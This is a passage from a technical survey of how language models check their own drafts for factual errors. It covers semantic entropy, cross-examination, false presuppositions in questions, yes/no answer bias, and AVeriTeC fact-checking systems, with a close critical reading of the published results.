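In the second row, for example, the entropy is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.56. The third row has the same entropy, although two of the three new answers support the draft in the second row and all three contradict it in the third. Semantic entropy measures disagreement among all the answers, so it's worth also checking whether the draft's claim is in the largest group.

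Averaging can also hide a problem. Suppose only one of the six questions is about the year and has an entropy of 1.39, while the other five get unanimous answers. The average is 0.23, which looks fairly safe. Farquhar and colleagues say the main source of errors was the difficulty of writing well-targeted questions.

The answering step is only partly factored. The prompt leaves out the claim but includes the biography up to that point, so an earlier error can still influence the answers.

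Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each statement was likely to be true. It also had a higher AUROC than a version that showed GPT-4 the new answers before asking whether the original one was true. With so few claims, an AUROC of around 0.75 would have a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05, so a small lead could be due to chance.

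A larger test covered six open models and five question sets with sentence-length answers, which don't require rebuilding questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

### Rebuilt questions on newer models

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested rebuilt questions on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. It compared the rebuilt questions with a simpler method that repeats the original request 10 times and checks whether each new text supports the claim. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models, using the best-scoring version of each method.

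| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| One question rebuilt from each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Original request repeated | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |

Rebuilt questions did worse with every model. They even did worse than asking the model to state its confidence, the opposite of what the 2024 results would suggest. They also need more model calls: for a text with 25 claims, writing one question per claim and answering each question six times takes 175 calls, while five repetitions of the original request are usually enough.

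Bouchard and colleagues attribute the problem to the small size of the claims, such as "Katherine Ryan was an actor." Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, and two answers can differ without either being wrong. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one correct answer but reveals the claim. Keeping the professions together in one claim allows a better question, "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?"

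Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims and six questions for each, which may explain part of the difference. They also included the original claim when they grouped the answers, whereas Bouchard and colleagues compared the new answers only with each other. If every new answer gave 1991, Bouchard's method would treat a draft's claim of 1987 as reliable. The 2026 results are therefore good evidence against asking one question about each tiny claim, but weaker evidence against rebuilt questions in general.

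### Cross-examination

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed list of questions with a conversation. An examiner model reads a claim and questions the model that wrote it. It can ask up to five rounds of follow-up questions before deciding whether the claim is correct. If it gives no clear decision, which happened in 9% to 15% of cases, the claim counts as rejected.

Some of the questions leave the disputed detail blank. GPT-3 gave Igor Stravinsky's birthplace as Zagreb, but when the examiner asked where he was born, it correctly answered Oranienbaum in Russia. Other questions test the claim indirectly. To check which of the Pevensie children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books is the second oldest, the examiner asked for their birth order and ages.

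Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. The table shows the share of false claims caught when ChatGPT played both roles. The cross-examination figures come from a majority vote over three examinations. The last column covers false claims that ChatGPT wrote because the prompt asked for a wrong answer.

| Dataset | "Are you sure?" | Cross-examination | Cross-examination of deliberate falsehoods |
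|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 25% | 76% | 87% |
| TriviaQA | 18% | 81% | 99% |
| Natural Questions | 29% | 76% | 94% |
| PopQA | 36% | 84% | 94% |

On PopQA, cross-examination rejected 15% of true claims, compared with 12% for "Are you sure?", so its improvement over the single question doesn't come from rejecting everything. The wording of the questions is only one possible reason for the improvement, because cross-examination also used about seven questions per examination and three examinations per claim.

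The effect of the follow-up questions is less clear than Cohen and colleagues suggest. They report that removing the follow-ups lowered GPT-3's F1 score on Natural Questions from 78.0 to 68.3, but 78.0 is the majority-vote score. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, so if the version without follow-ups was also a single examination, nearly all of the drop came from losing the vote. On the other three datasets, a single examination with follow-ups scored 0.4 to 3.9 points higher than the version without them.

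In about 30% of the examinations that Cohen and colleagues read closely, the examiner asked for evidence. This can backfire when the answering model can rely only on its memory. GPT-3 correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. When the examiner asked which club he joined that year, GPT-3 answered Sporting CP, the club he was leaving. When the examiner then asked for proof, the model replied that Sporting CP had released official documents confirming the transfer.

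The answerer also sees its original claim during the examination, so it may copy that claim. Using a different model as the examiner would not prevent this. A later system, *Cross-Examiner* (2025), asks yes/no follow-up questions about a model's explanation of its answer. For each question, it writes down in advance the reply that would be consistent with the explanation, a step missing from Chain-of-Verification.

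A second model can also review a text without questioning the model that wrote it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that about 28% of the problems reported in such reviews were real, compared with 25% when the same model wrote and reviewed the text, so changing models did little to reduce the share of false alarms.

### When the answers agree and are wrong

None of the three methods solves the problem of firmly held false beliefs, which produce consistent answers. The papers acknowledge this in different ways:

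- Agrawal and colleagues separate inventions from errors that the model learned from its training data, such as the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. They study only inventions and suggest that better training data could reduce the learned errors.
- Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address cases where a model is confidently and systematically wrong. They consider these a separate problem that needs its own solution.
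- Cohen and colleagues found that the answerer had given at least one wrong answer in about 80% of the examinations that accepted a false claim. They suggest that the model may have learned a set of false facts that are consistent with each other.

Tan and colleagues compared semantic entropy with asking directly whether the answer was true, using four models and two datasets. The table shows the AUROC range for errors that varied between samples and for errors that stayed the same.

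| Kind of error | Semantic entropy | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Varies between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Same in every sample | 0.36–0.54 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that never varies. The direct question did better on these errors in seven of the eight comparisons, though it was far from reliable. This is another reason to combine the two kinds of questions, as Agrawal and colleagues did. Open questions expose answers the model makes up on the spot, and a direct question sometimes exposes an error the model repeats every time.

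Errors can also become more consistent within a single text. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy for false claims by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first one in a run. These later claims were nearly four times as common as the first ones overall, and about twice as common in the largest model. The comparison left out true claims, so it doesn't show how much harder the later errors are to tell apart from true statements. A possible remedy is the method in *IUQ* (2026), which also lowers the confidence assigned to claims that follow an inconsistent one, by an amount that shrinks with distance.

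Cross-examination has an advantage over repeating the same question because a settled false belief may conflict with something else the model gets right. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has 8 vertices, when it has 6. Under cross-examination, it repeated the wrong number but correctly said that an octahedron has 8 faces and 12 edges. In any convex polyhedron, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2. ChatGPT's numbers give 8 − 12 + 8 = 4, so at least one had to be wrong. The examiner had all three numbers and still accepted the claim.

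## Leading and presupposing questions: what experiments on language models show

A false claim is harder to deny when a question presupposes it than when a closed question states it outright.

Suppose the draft is wrong and Ilse Brandt never won the Lindqvist Medal. If the question is "Did Brandt win the medal in 1987?", the answerer can deny the claim by replying "no". If the question is "Did the jury regret giving Brandt the medal in 1987?", both "yes" and "no" accept that Brandt won.

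Linguists identify presuppositions by negating a sentence and checking what it still implies, as Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) explain in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*. "The jury regretted giving Brandt the medal" and "The jury didn't regret giving Brandt the medal" both imply that she got it. Anyone writing verification questions can use the same test by turning the question into a statement, negating it, and checking what still has to be true.

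People miss false presuppositions too. According to the research that Sieker and colleagues review, people process presuppositions quickly and shallowly, and often find them more persuasive than direct assertions. People are also more likely to accept a presupposition if it is plausible. For example, a listener who doesn't know what pets you own is more likely to accept "I have to take my dog to the vet" than the same sentence about a penguin.

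### Common triggers and how to rewrite them

Linguists use the term "triggers" for words and constructions that introduce presuppositions. The table shows some common triggers, with invented examples. Each rewrite consists of a check on the presupposition, followed by an open question.

| Trigger | Presupposing question | Check this first | Then ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | How large was the cash prize that came with the medal? | What, if anything, do winners receive besides the medal? | How much money did the 1987 winner receive? |
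| "why" | Why did the jury choose Brandt in 1987? | Who won the Lindqvist Medal in 1987? | What reasons did the jury give? |
| "again" | When did Brandt win the medal again? | How many times, if any, has Brandt won the medal? | In which years did she win it? |
| "realize" | When did Brandt realize that the catalyst was toxic? | What have tests shown about the catalyst's safety? | When did Brandt learn the results? |
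| "stop" | When did Brandt stop teaching? | What jobs has Brandt held? | When did she leave each one? |
| "after" | Where did Brandt work after leaving Sweden? | In which countries has Brandt lived? | Where did she work in each country? |

The second question is worth asking only if the first answer supports the presupposition. Phrases such as "if any" also make it easier for the answerer to say there is nothing to report.

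### The same political facts in direct and loaded questions

An answerer could accept a false presupposition simply because it doesn't know the facts. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested this by asking about the same facts in different ways. They took the positions of four German parties from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official tool that helps voters compare parties, and wrote three kinds of questions in German:

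- direct questions about a true claim, where the right answer was "yes"
- direct questions about the opposite, false claim, where the right answer was "no"
- loaded questions that presupposed the false claim, such as whether voters had "discovered" that the center-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a German currency

There were 147 direct questions of each kind and 882 loaded ones. Each model answered every question three times, and human annotators judged the replies to the loaded questions. Admitting to not knowing enough counted as rejecting the false claim.

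| Model | True claim confirmed (direct) | False claim denied (direct) | False claim rejected (loaded) | False claim accepted (loaded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 43.1% | 10.4% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.7% | 50.2% | 20.7% | 31.3% |

The remaining replies to loaded questions were too vague to classify. All three models rejected false claims much less often when the question presupposed them. The direct questions were not strong tests either. If every wrong answer to a direct question about a false claim was a "yes", the likelihood ratio of a "yes" is about 2.5 for GPT-4o and about 1.1 for Llama.

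Knowing the facts helped GPT-4o reject false presuppositions, but it did not always do so. When all six of its direct answers about a fact were right, it rejected the false presupposition in all three attempts for only 53% of the loaded questions. When at most one direct answer was right, it accepted the false presupposition in all three attempts for 85% of them. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models may imitate people's reluctance to contradict each other. Some of the facts may also have been missing from the models' training data, because the party positions came from the June 2024 European election and the models dated from April and May.

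Sieker and colleagues used the same models to study which false presuppositions are easiest to miss. Their 1,104 German prompts placed a politician at a rival party's conference, doing something likely, such as giving a speech, or unlikely, such as performing karaoke. GPT-4o rejected 84% of these false presuppositions, far more than in the study of party positions, perhaps because the scenarios were deliberately implausible. Llama rejected only 16% and Mistral 2%.

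Even within this set, GPT-4o accepted 18% of the false presuppositions about likely activities but only 2% of those about unlikely ones. It also rejected fewer when the two parties were politically close. Its acceptance rate was between 4% and 14% for all seven types of trigger, and trigger type had no significant effect after controlling for the other factors. Adding "not" or "possibly" to the question made no significant difference for GPT-4o either. Replacing one trigger with another is therefore unlikely to fix a question that still presupposes the disputed claim.

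### Stronger presuppositions and models that reason

Newer models can reason step by step before replying, which might help them notice a false presupposition. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested this with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They worded each claim in five ways and gave the prompts to six models, both with reasoning off or at its minimum and with more reasoning.

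The table shows results for two of the models with reasoning on. In each pair, the first figure is the share of true claims the model agreed with, and the second is the share of false claims it failed to challenge. The example is the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza is east of the Nile.

| Wording | What the user does | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Asks whether the claim is true | 80% / 16% | 64% / 21% |
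| Mild presupposition | Mentions hearing the claim and asks for more information | 84% / 21% | 74% / 31% |
| Clear presupposition | Calls the claim widely accepted and asks for more evidence | 86% / 24% | 78% / 37% |
| Writing request | Mentions credible sources and asks for help writing an article that confirms it | 89% / 30% | 78% / 50% |
| Writing demand | Orders a detailed report that confirms it | 91% / 41% | 81% / 70% |

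Both figures rise as the wording becomes more insistent, so agreement becomes less informative. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the likelihood ratio of agreement is at least 5.0 with the neutral wording, 3.6 with the clear presupposition and 2.2 with the writing demand. For GPT-OSS 20B, the minimums are 3.0, 2.1 and 1.2. These are minimums because some of the unchallenged false claims got a neutral reply rather than agreement.

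Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. With reasoning on, the six models still left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged on average across the five wordings, and 37% to 70% with the writing demand. The 37% to 70% range is not a failure rate for questions, because the two strongest wordings ask for supporting text. The models left 21% to 37% of false claims unchallenged with the mild and clear presuppositions, compared with 15% to 21% with the neutral wording.

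The neutral wording is also a closed question, so the study measures the added harm of a presupposition but not how much better an open question would do.

Models can also use their reasoning to look for support for a false claim. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had endorsed a false claim. In 57% of the responses, the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning, and in most of those cases it then built on small errors it made while gathering supporting evidence. In 43% of the responses, the model left out contrary evidence, picked only supporting points or misrepresented facts. About 12% included invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for supporting text. A verification prompt that asks for "evidence that Brandt won the medal" could cause the same problem.

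### Do models simply prefer "yes"?

In survey research, acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Several studies have found that language models lean towards "no", although the results so far could suggest that they share this bias.

Braun concludes that models favor the word "no" in English whether it means agreeing or disagreeing, but the published counts better fit a tendency to disagree. In one version, the question was whether the model disagreed with a statement, so "no" meant agreement. All five models replied "no" less often than they had chosen the option for agreement in a neutral question. GPT-4o, for example, had chosen that option 2,129 times but replied "no" only 1,476 times. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) did find a preference for the word "no" in judgments of whether a text was positive or negative, separate from a tendency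 to judge texts as negative.

The language of the question may also matter. Changing a neutral choice to a yes/no question made GPT-4o choose "no" 70% more often in English but 24% less often in German. Braun found no consistent pattern across models in German, but GPT-4o's German result fits its tendency to answer "yes" to the German political questions.

Missing knowledge is another likely cause. A 2024 paper, *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, reported that models lean towards "no" on yes/no versions of difficult reasoning questions. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, then sorted questions by whether a model knew the answer, held a wrong answer or had no relevant knowledge. They compared yes/no questions with a choice between two written-out answers. Models leaned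 more towards "no" in the yes/no format, especially when they had no relevant knowledge.

Offering "unanswerable" as a third reply usually reduced the lean towards "no", but some models overused it. When GPT-4o lacked the relevant knowledge, between 55% and 62% of its "no" replies changed to "unanswerable". When it knew the answer, only 7% of its correct "no" replies changed, compared with 60% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Asking models to reason step by step generally increased the lean towards "no".

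Recent models also differ in which answers they favour. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias in the yes/no test, mostly towards the word "no" and partly towards whichever option came last.

GPT-5.6-Luna at its lowest reasoning setting showed almost no bias when Huang asked each question both ways round. But when the options were labeled A and B, it clearly preferred the affirmative one. Asking a question both ways round can therefore miss a bias. In another test, the models wrote their decisions in their own words and a second model classified them. Two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the decisions they both scored. The study used moral dilemmas, which have no answer key, so it measures consistency rather than factual accuracy.

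Leading wording can make models lean strongly towards "yes" even when they otherwise prefer "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* compared questions beginning "Is it incorrect that" with questions beginning "Is it not correct that". Claude Opus 4.7 replied "yes" to 10% of the first kind and 66% of the second. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 24% and 85%. The researchers scored the two wordings as equivalent, but the second can sound like a request for agreement, so "yes" might mean "yes, it is correct". Some of the difference may come from this ambiguity rather than a bias. Either way, a verification question should avoid "Is it not correct that", because a program can't tell which meaning of "yes" it has received.

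A model that tends to answer "no" can still accept false presuppositions. If the jury never chose Brandt, answering "no" to "Did the jury regret choosing Brandt?" still implies that it did. Measuring how often a model says "no" therefore doesn't show whether it objects to false presuppositions.

### The cost of checking every presupposition

One remedy is for the model to list everything a question takes for granted, fact-check each item, and then either answer the question or correct it. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) examined how this affects ordinary questions. They used four collections that include questions with false presuppositions and questions with only true ones. The questions came from search engine users, a Reddit forum, a database of facts and a set of cancer myths.

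Wang and colleagues tested several methods on five models. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5. For a question with a false presupposition, a 5 meant the answer clearly corrected it. For an ordinary question, a 5 meant the answer didn't challenge it. The table shows the share of Gemini 3 Flash's answers to the cancer questions that scored 5 when the model had no outside evidence.

| Method | False presuppositions | True presuppositions |
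|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 29% | 100% |
| Look for errors in the question while answering | 54% | 55% |
| List the presuppositions and check each one | 57% | 63% |
| First decide whether the question has a false assumption | 92% | 5% |
| Prompt optimized on false presuppositions only | 97% | 21% |
| Prompt optimized on both kinds of questions | 50% | 96% |

Methods that caught more false presuppositions generally also challenged more true ones. A test with only false presuppositions would not show this and would rank the prompt in the fifth row highest.

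Wang and colleagues labeled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found false presuppositions in about 13%. They weighted the scores by that rate and concluded that answering directly was the best method. For Gemini 3 Flash on the cancer questions, however, the published scores for answering directly and for using the prompt optimized on both kinds of questions are tied at about 4.65 out of 5, averaged over the four evidence settings. The weighting also counts repeating a cancer myth as no worse than wrongly correcting a sound question, so a developer who considers the myth more harmful would have good reason to choose the optimized prompt.

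The weak point was the fact-checking step. Wang and colleagues tested it separately by giving models correctly extracted presuppositions to label true or false. These were the results for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning off:

| Source of presuppositions | Evidence | False ones rejected | True ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of facts | None | 92% | 26% |
| Database of facts | Web search | 94% | 24% |
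| Cancer questions | None | 93% | 67% |
| Cancer questions | Web search | 96% | 69% |

Without evidence, the four small open models rejected between 74% and 91% of the true presuppositions from the database. On the cancer questions without evidence, reasoning raised Gemini's rejection rate for true presuppositions from 67% to 78%.

With web search, Gemini is about 4 times as likely to reject a false presupposition as a true one for the database items, but only 1.4 times as likely for the cancer questions. If 1,000 questions each had one presupposition and 130 of those were false, Gemini would reject 122 false presuppositions and 206 true ones at the database rates, compared with 125 false ones and 600 true ones at the cancer rates. Most questions have several presuppositions, which makes a wrong rejection more likely. If each true presupposition has a 24% chance of rejection and the errors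 are independent, a question with three true presuppositions has a 56% chance of at least one wrong rejection.

The fact-checking prompt allowed only "true" or "false", so the checkers couldn't report insufficient evidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers often reject presuppositions they can't verify. Song and colleagues found a similar tendency to answer "no" when models lacked knowledge. A third label for insufficient evidence might therefore prevent many false alarms, although neither study tested it on this task.

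On the cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash usually ignored or reinforced false presuppositions when it answered directly without evidence, but it rejected most of the true ones when it labeled presuppositions one at a time. Making a model more skeptical in general would reduce the first mistake and increase the second.

### What changes when a model writes the questions

Most of these experiments used questions like those a user might ask, whereas a model checking a draft writes its own. Direct evidence on self-written questions comes mainly from small comparisons, such as the yes/no test in Chain-of-Verification. The effects probably carry over to factored answering, because the answering model cannot reliably distinguish a person's questions from a model's.

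Errors in a draft may be harder to catch than those in these experiments. A model's false statements usually sound plausible, and GPT-4o accepted plausible false presuppositions nearly ten times as often as implausible ones. Some errors will also match false beliefs held by the model answering the questions, and GPT-4o almost always accepted presuppositions that matched its own false beliefs.

A model's confidence in its answer is unlikely to reveal a bad question. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that ordinary confidence helps show whether an answer is right, but not whether the question makes sense. On real questions with false presuppositions, methods trained to detect the problem from the models' outputs scored 0.50 to 0.54, where 0.50 is chance. A method that used the models' internal states did better. The study tested models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones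 might differ.

However, unlike a chatbot, which has to deal with the user's wording, a system that writes its own questions can remove a risky presupposition before asking, without having to guess whether it is true.

The presuppositions that remain in a self-check are usually other claims from the draft, so the system can test them in order. For Brandt, it could ask who has won the Lindqvist Medal, then what year she won it, and what reasons the jury gave. If the first search finds a complete list of winners without her name, the later questions no longer make sense, and the system should remove or correct the claims that depend on her winning. If it finds no list, those claims remain unverified.

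## Fact-checking published claims: the questions and search text used in AVeriTeC systems

Journalists who check published claims leave a record of which questions settled each one, and a system that checks a model's draft has no such record. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collects 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organizations investigated. Annotators broke each investigation into questions, answers and evidence.

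### Questions written from finished fact-checks

The annotators worked in stages, and nobody saw the same claim twice.

1. One annotator picks out the main claim in a fact-checking article and adds any missing context, such as the country in "unemployment is rising".
2. A second annotator reads the article and turns the journalist's reasoning into questions, then answers each one from the web. Every answer needs a source other than the article itself, and the annotators' search tool shows only pages from before the claim. If there is no answer to be found, the annotator marks the question unanswerable.
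3. A third annotator, who has not seen the article, reads only the questions and answers and chooses a verdict: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence (which includes cherry-picking). If this differs from the second annotator's verdict, new annotators repeat both stages. A second disagreement removes the claim.

Stage 3 can catch questions that don't test their claim, like the one about Texas's secession in Chain-of-Verification, because their answers would not lead a newcomer to the right verdict.

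The annotators wrote about 2.6 questions per claim. Only 17% of the answers were a plain yes or no, so most questions were open. Some were not neutral. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a politician's claim that the US had cut greenhouse emissions in previous years. One question was "When did greenhouse gas emissions drop in US?", which presupposes the claim. Another was whether emissions rose after 2017. They rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018, and the verdict was "conflicting evidence".

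Good questions also make good search queries. Schlichtkrull and colleagues searched Google for evidence on 20 claims, using the claim and questions written by a small language model as queries, and found useful evidence for 9. They would have found it for 16 with the annotators' questions. That gap is an upper limit on what better question writing could add, because the annotators had read the finished fact-check and knew what to look for, unlike a checker who starts from the claim alone.

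### Scoring questions by their wording

To score a system's questions, AVeriTeC compares them with the annotators' questions using METEOR, a measure of how many words two texts share. An algorithm pairs each reference question with a different generated one so that the total is as high as possible. If Y is the set of reference questions, Ŷ the set of generated ones and f the METEOR score of a pair, then

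score = (1 / |Y|) × max Σ f(ŷ, y)

where the sum runs over the matched pairs. A second version scores questions together with their answers. The main measure, called the AVeriTeC score, is the share of claims with a correct verdict and a question-and-answer score of at least 0.25.

Two careful people can fail this test. When a second set of annotators redid 100 claims, their questions scored 0.28 on average against the first set, and their questions and answers together scored 0.22, below the cutoff. For a claim about drinking in South Africa, two annotators asked different but reasonable questions: one asked where the country ranked in alcohol consumption, and the other asked for the average consumption per person.

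The systems in a 2024 competition on this dataset easily beat the human figures, with question scores of up to 0.49, partly because the formula doesn't penalize extra questions, up to a limit of ten. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that submitting each question three times raised a simple system's question-and-answer score by 2 points. They also had people rate 278 sets of evidence from the competition. The ratings for relevance and for coverage of the reference evidence had almost no correlation with the automatic score (0.01 or less). In one case, evidence scored well because its wording was similar to the reference, even though its numbers were different.

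The question scores are therefore weak evidence of whether one question tests a claim better than another. Verdict accuracy is better evidence.

### InFact: ten questions for each claim

The system that won the 2024 competition wrote its questions before searching. *INFACT* (Rothermel, Braun and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's six steps, all using a prompted model with no extra training.

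1. The model restates the claim using its author, date and source. This helps with claims such as "Joe Biden's income has increased recently," where "recently" depends on the date.
2. It writes ten questions, guided by sample questions and advice from a handbook for journalists.
3. It turns each question into one or more search queries, and each query returns five documents.
4. It reads the documents in order of similarity to the query until one answers the question. If none does, it drops the question.
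5. It reads all the questions and answers, notes what is still missing and gives a verdict.
6. It writes a short justification.

Rothermel and colleagues removed steps one at a time and measured the accuracy of the verdicts on 500 claims.

| Version | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full InFact | 72.4% | 60.2% | 61.8% |
| Claim not restated | 71.8% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Questions used as queries | 70.2% | 59.6% | 65.0% |
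| No questions, queries written from the claim | 68.8% | 54.8% | 52.9% |
| Questions answered from memory | 71.0% | 56.8% | 67.0% |
| Verdict from memory, no questions | 52.6% | 36.2% | 67.0% |

Journalists mostly pick doubtful claims to check, and 61% of these were false. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 61.0%, slightly more than the full system with GPT-4o mini and slightly less than with Llama. With GPT-4o, InFact's "supported" verdict was informative, since it was 9.5 times as likely for a supported claim (91 of 122) as for a refuted one (24 of 305).

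With the question step, the full system scored 4 to 9 percentage points higher than the version that searched from the claim. The gain with GPT-4o is 18 claims, which could be partly chance, but the full system did better with all three models. Better questions are only one possible cause, because the version without questions read ten documents in total, while the full system could read at least five per question and reduced them to short answers before the verdict.

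Rewriting a question as a search query mattered less. It raised GPT-4o's score by 2 points, made almost no difference to GPT-4o mini's, and lowered Llama's by 3 points.

The last two rows are the most surprising. Without search, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 52.6% to 71.0% when it first wrote ten questions and answered them from memory, as in Chain-of-Verification. Adding search raised it by only another 1.4 points. This is partly because the GPT models, when asked directly, often replied that there was not enough information, which is rarely the right label in this dataset. Answering questions first led them to give a definite verdict. Llama already did so readily when asked directly, and its accuracy did not improve. The models' training data may also have included the published fact-checks, since the claims dated from 2020 and the data for all three models ran up to 2023.

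InFact was not responsible for some of its apparent errors. Rothermel and colleagues read 20 of its wrong verdicts and blame only 6 clearly on the system. In another case, the claim was that *Scientific American* had warned that 5G was unsafe. The reference fact-check examined whether 5G is safe, which doesn't settle whether the magazine gave that warning. The annotators had not caught this when they checked for sufficient evidence.

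### HerO: searching with an imagined article

Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that many of the top teams in the competition considered it essential to write questions before searching. The runner-up, HerO, instead had a model write a passage from an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim and searched with that passage (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2024, *HerO at AVeriTeC*). The passage may be wrong, but it is meant to resemble a real article closely enough in vocabulary and subject for the search to find one.

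1. Llama 3.1 70B writes eight passages. The prompt allows each one to support the claim, refute it, report conflicting evidence or find too little evidence.
2. A keyword search with the claim and the passages selects 10,000 sentences from the documents collected for that claim.
3. A dense retriever turns the claim and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers), and HerO averages the nine. The ten sentences whose vectors are closest to the average become the evidence.
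4. A smaller model reads each sentence and writes a question that it answers.
5. A Llama model trained on AVeriTeC's verdicts judges the claim.

If c is the claim, d₁ to d₈ are the passages and g turns text into a vector, the search vector is

v = [g(c) + g(d₁) + … + g(d₈)] / 9

The claim itself has a weight of only one ninth, so the model's guesses dominate the search.

HerO writes its questions in step 4, after the search is over, so they cannot affect it. If the search for Ilse Brandt found a sentence about prizes she won in the 1980s, HerO would write a question about those prizes, whether or not they included the Lindqvist Medal. Such questions describe the evidence without testing the claim. HerO's question score was still higher than InFact's, 0.48 to 0.45, which is another reason to distrust that measure.

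The imagined passages raised the retrieval score slightly, from 0.26 with the claim alone to 0.28, measured by word overlap with the annotators' answers. Adding the vector ranking to a plain keyword search had raised it much more, from 0.19 to 0.26. Training the judge helped most, raising the accuracy of its verdicts from 54% to 75%.

InFact beat HerO by 63% to 57% on the main measure, but the two systems used different models to judge the evidence, so the result can't show whether questions or imagined passages make better search text. Other systems still search with the claim itself. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 models using a process that sends the claim to Google and keeps the title and extract of the top result. Every model gets the same query, so the comparison doesn't measure how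 well the models write queries.

### Supporting, refuting and neutral passages

HerO's search text can favor one side of a claim, which might bias the evidence it retrieves and then the verdict. Bakke and Heggelund tested this in *(Fact) Check Your Bias* on 500 claims, using a smaller version of HerO with Llama 3.1 8B. They told the model to write passages that supported the claim, refuted it or presented both sides, and left the later steps unchanged.

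One claim was that Sean Connery wrote a letter to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The supporting passage cited Walter Isaacson's biography of Jobs but dated it 2008, three years before it was published. The refuting passage called the story a popular myth.

| Passages | "Supported" verdicts | "Refuted" verdicts | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerO's usual prompt | 142 | 334 | 0.518 |
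| Supporting | 162 | 314 | 0.480 |
| Refuting | 142 | 330 | 0.490 |
| Neutral | 141 | 334 | 0.522 |

Bakke and Heggelund conclude that the judging step is robust to changes in the evidence, because the verdict totals barely changed even though about half of the retrieved documents were unique to each slant. There are reasons to think the evidence changed less than these figures suggest and the verdicts changed more.

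The "half" comes from Jaccard similarity, the number of documents two searches share divided by the number found by either. It was 0.42 for the supporting and refuting passages, the most different pair, and 0.56 for the refuting and neutral ones. When two lists of equal length have a Jaccard similarity of J, they share 2J / (1 + J) of their documents. That is 59% for the first pair and 72% for the second, so most of what the judge could read was the same. For the one claim the paper follows in detail, three of the four searches returned the same top three pieces of evidence, and the fourth returned two of them.

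Verdicts that changed in opposite directions also cancel out in the totals. If 40 claims moved from "refuted" to "supported" and 20 moved the other way, the table would show a change of 20. With the refuting passages, the totals barely moved, but the AVeriTeC score fell by 0.028, or 14 claims. Some of those losses may come from evidence that fell below the 0.25 cutoff. But for the claim followed in detail, a false allegation that a politician's company had committed hospice fraud, the four searches led to three different verdicts. To measure the effect properly, one would count how many claims got a different verdict under each slant and compare that with the number that change verdict when the same prompt runs twice.

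The slant was also weaker than intended. The model refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims when asked for a supporting passage, including for "5G causes COVID-19". With the other prompts, it did so for 2 to 5 claims. However, it refused only about 2 of the 8 passages for each affected claim, and four fifths of the claims had no refusals, so refusals can't be the whole explanation.

The source of the documents probably matters more. Like most teams in the competition, HerO searched a collection that the organizers had prepared for each claim, with 955 documents on average. The organizers ran Google searches based on the claim and the annotators' questions and answers, then added the annotators' own evidence and some irrelevant pages. HerO therefore only had to rank evidence that other people's good queries had already found. On the open web, a slanted query can miss that evidence completely.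 RARR's peach example shows how a single different page can reverse a verdict.

The experiment is good evidence that a slanted query does limited harm when the collection is small and contains the answer, but it is much weaker evidence about how query wording affects a search of the whole web. The same caution applies to InFact, which used the same collections and gained little from rewriting its questions.

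### When the model already knows the evidence

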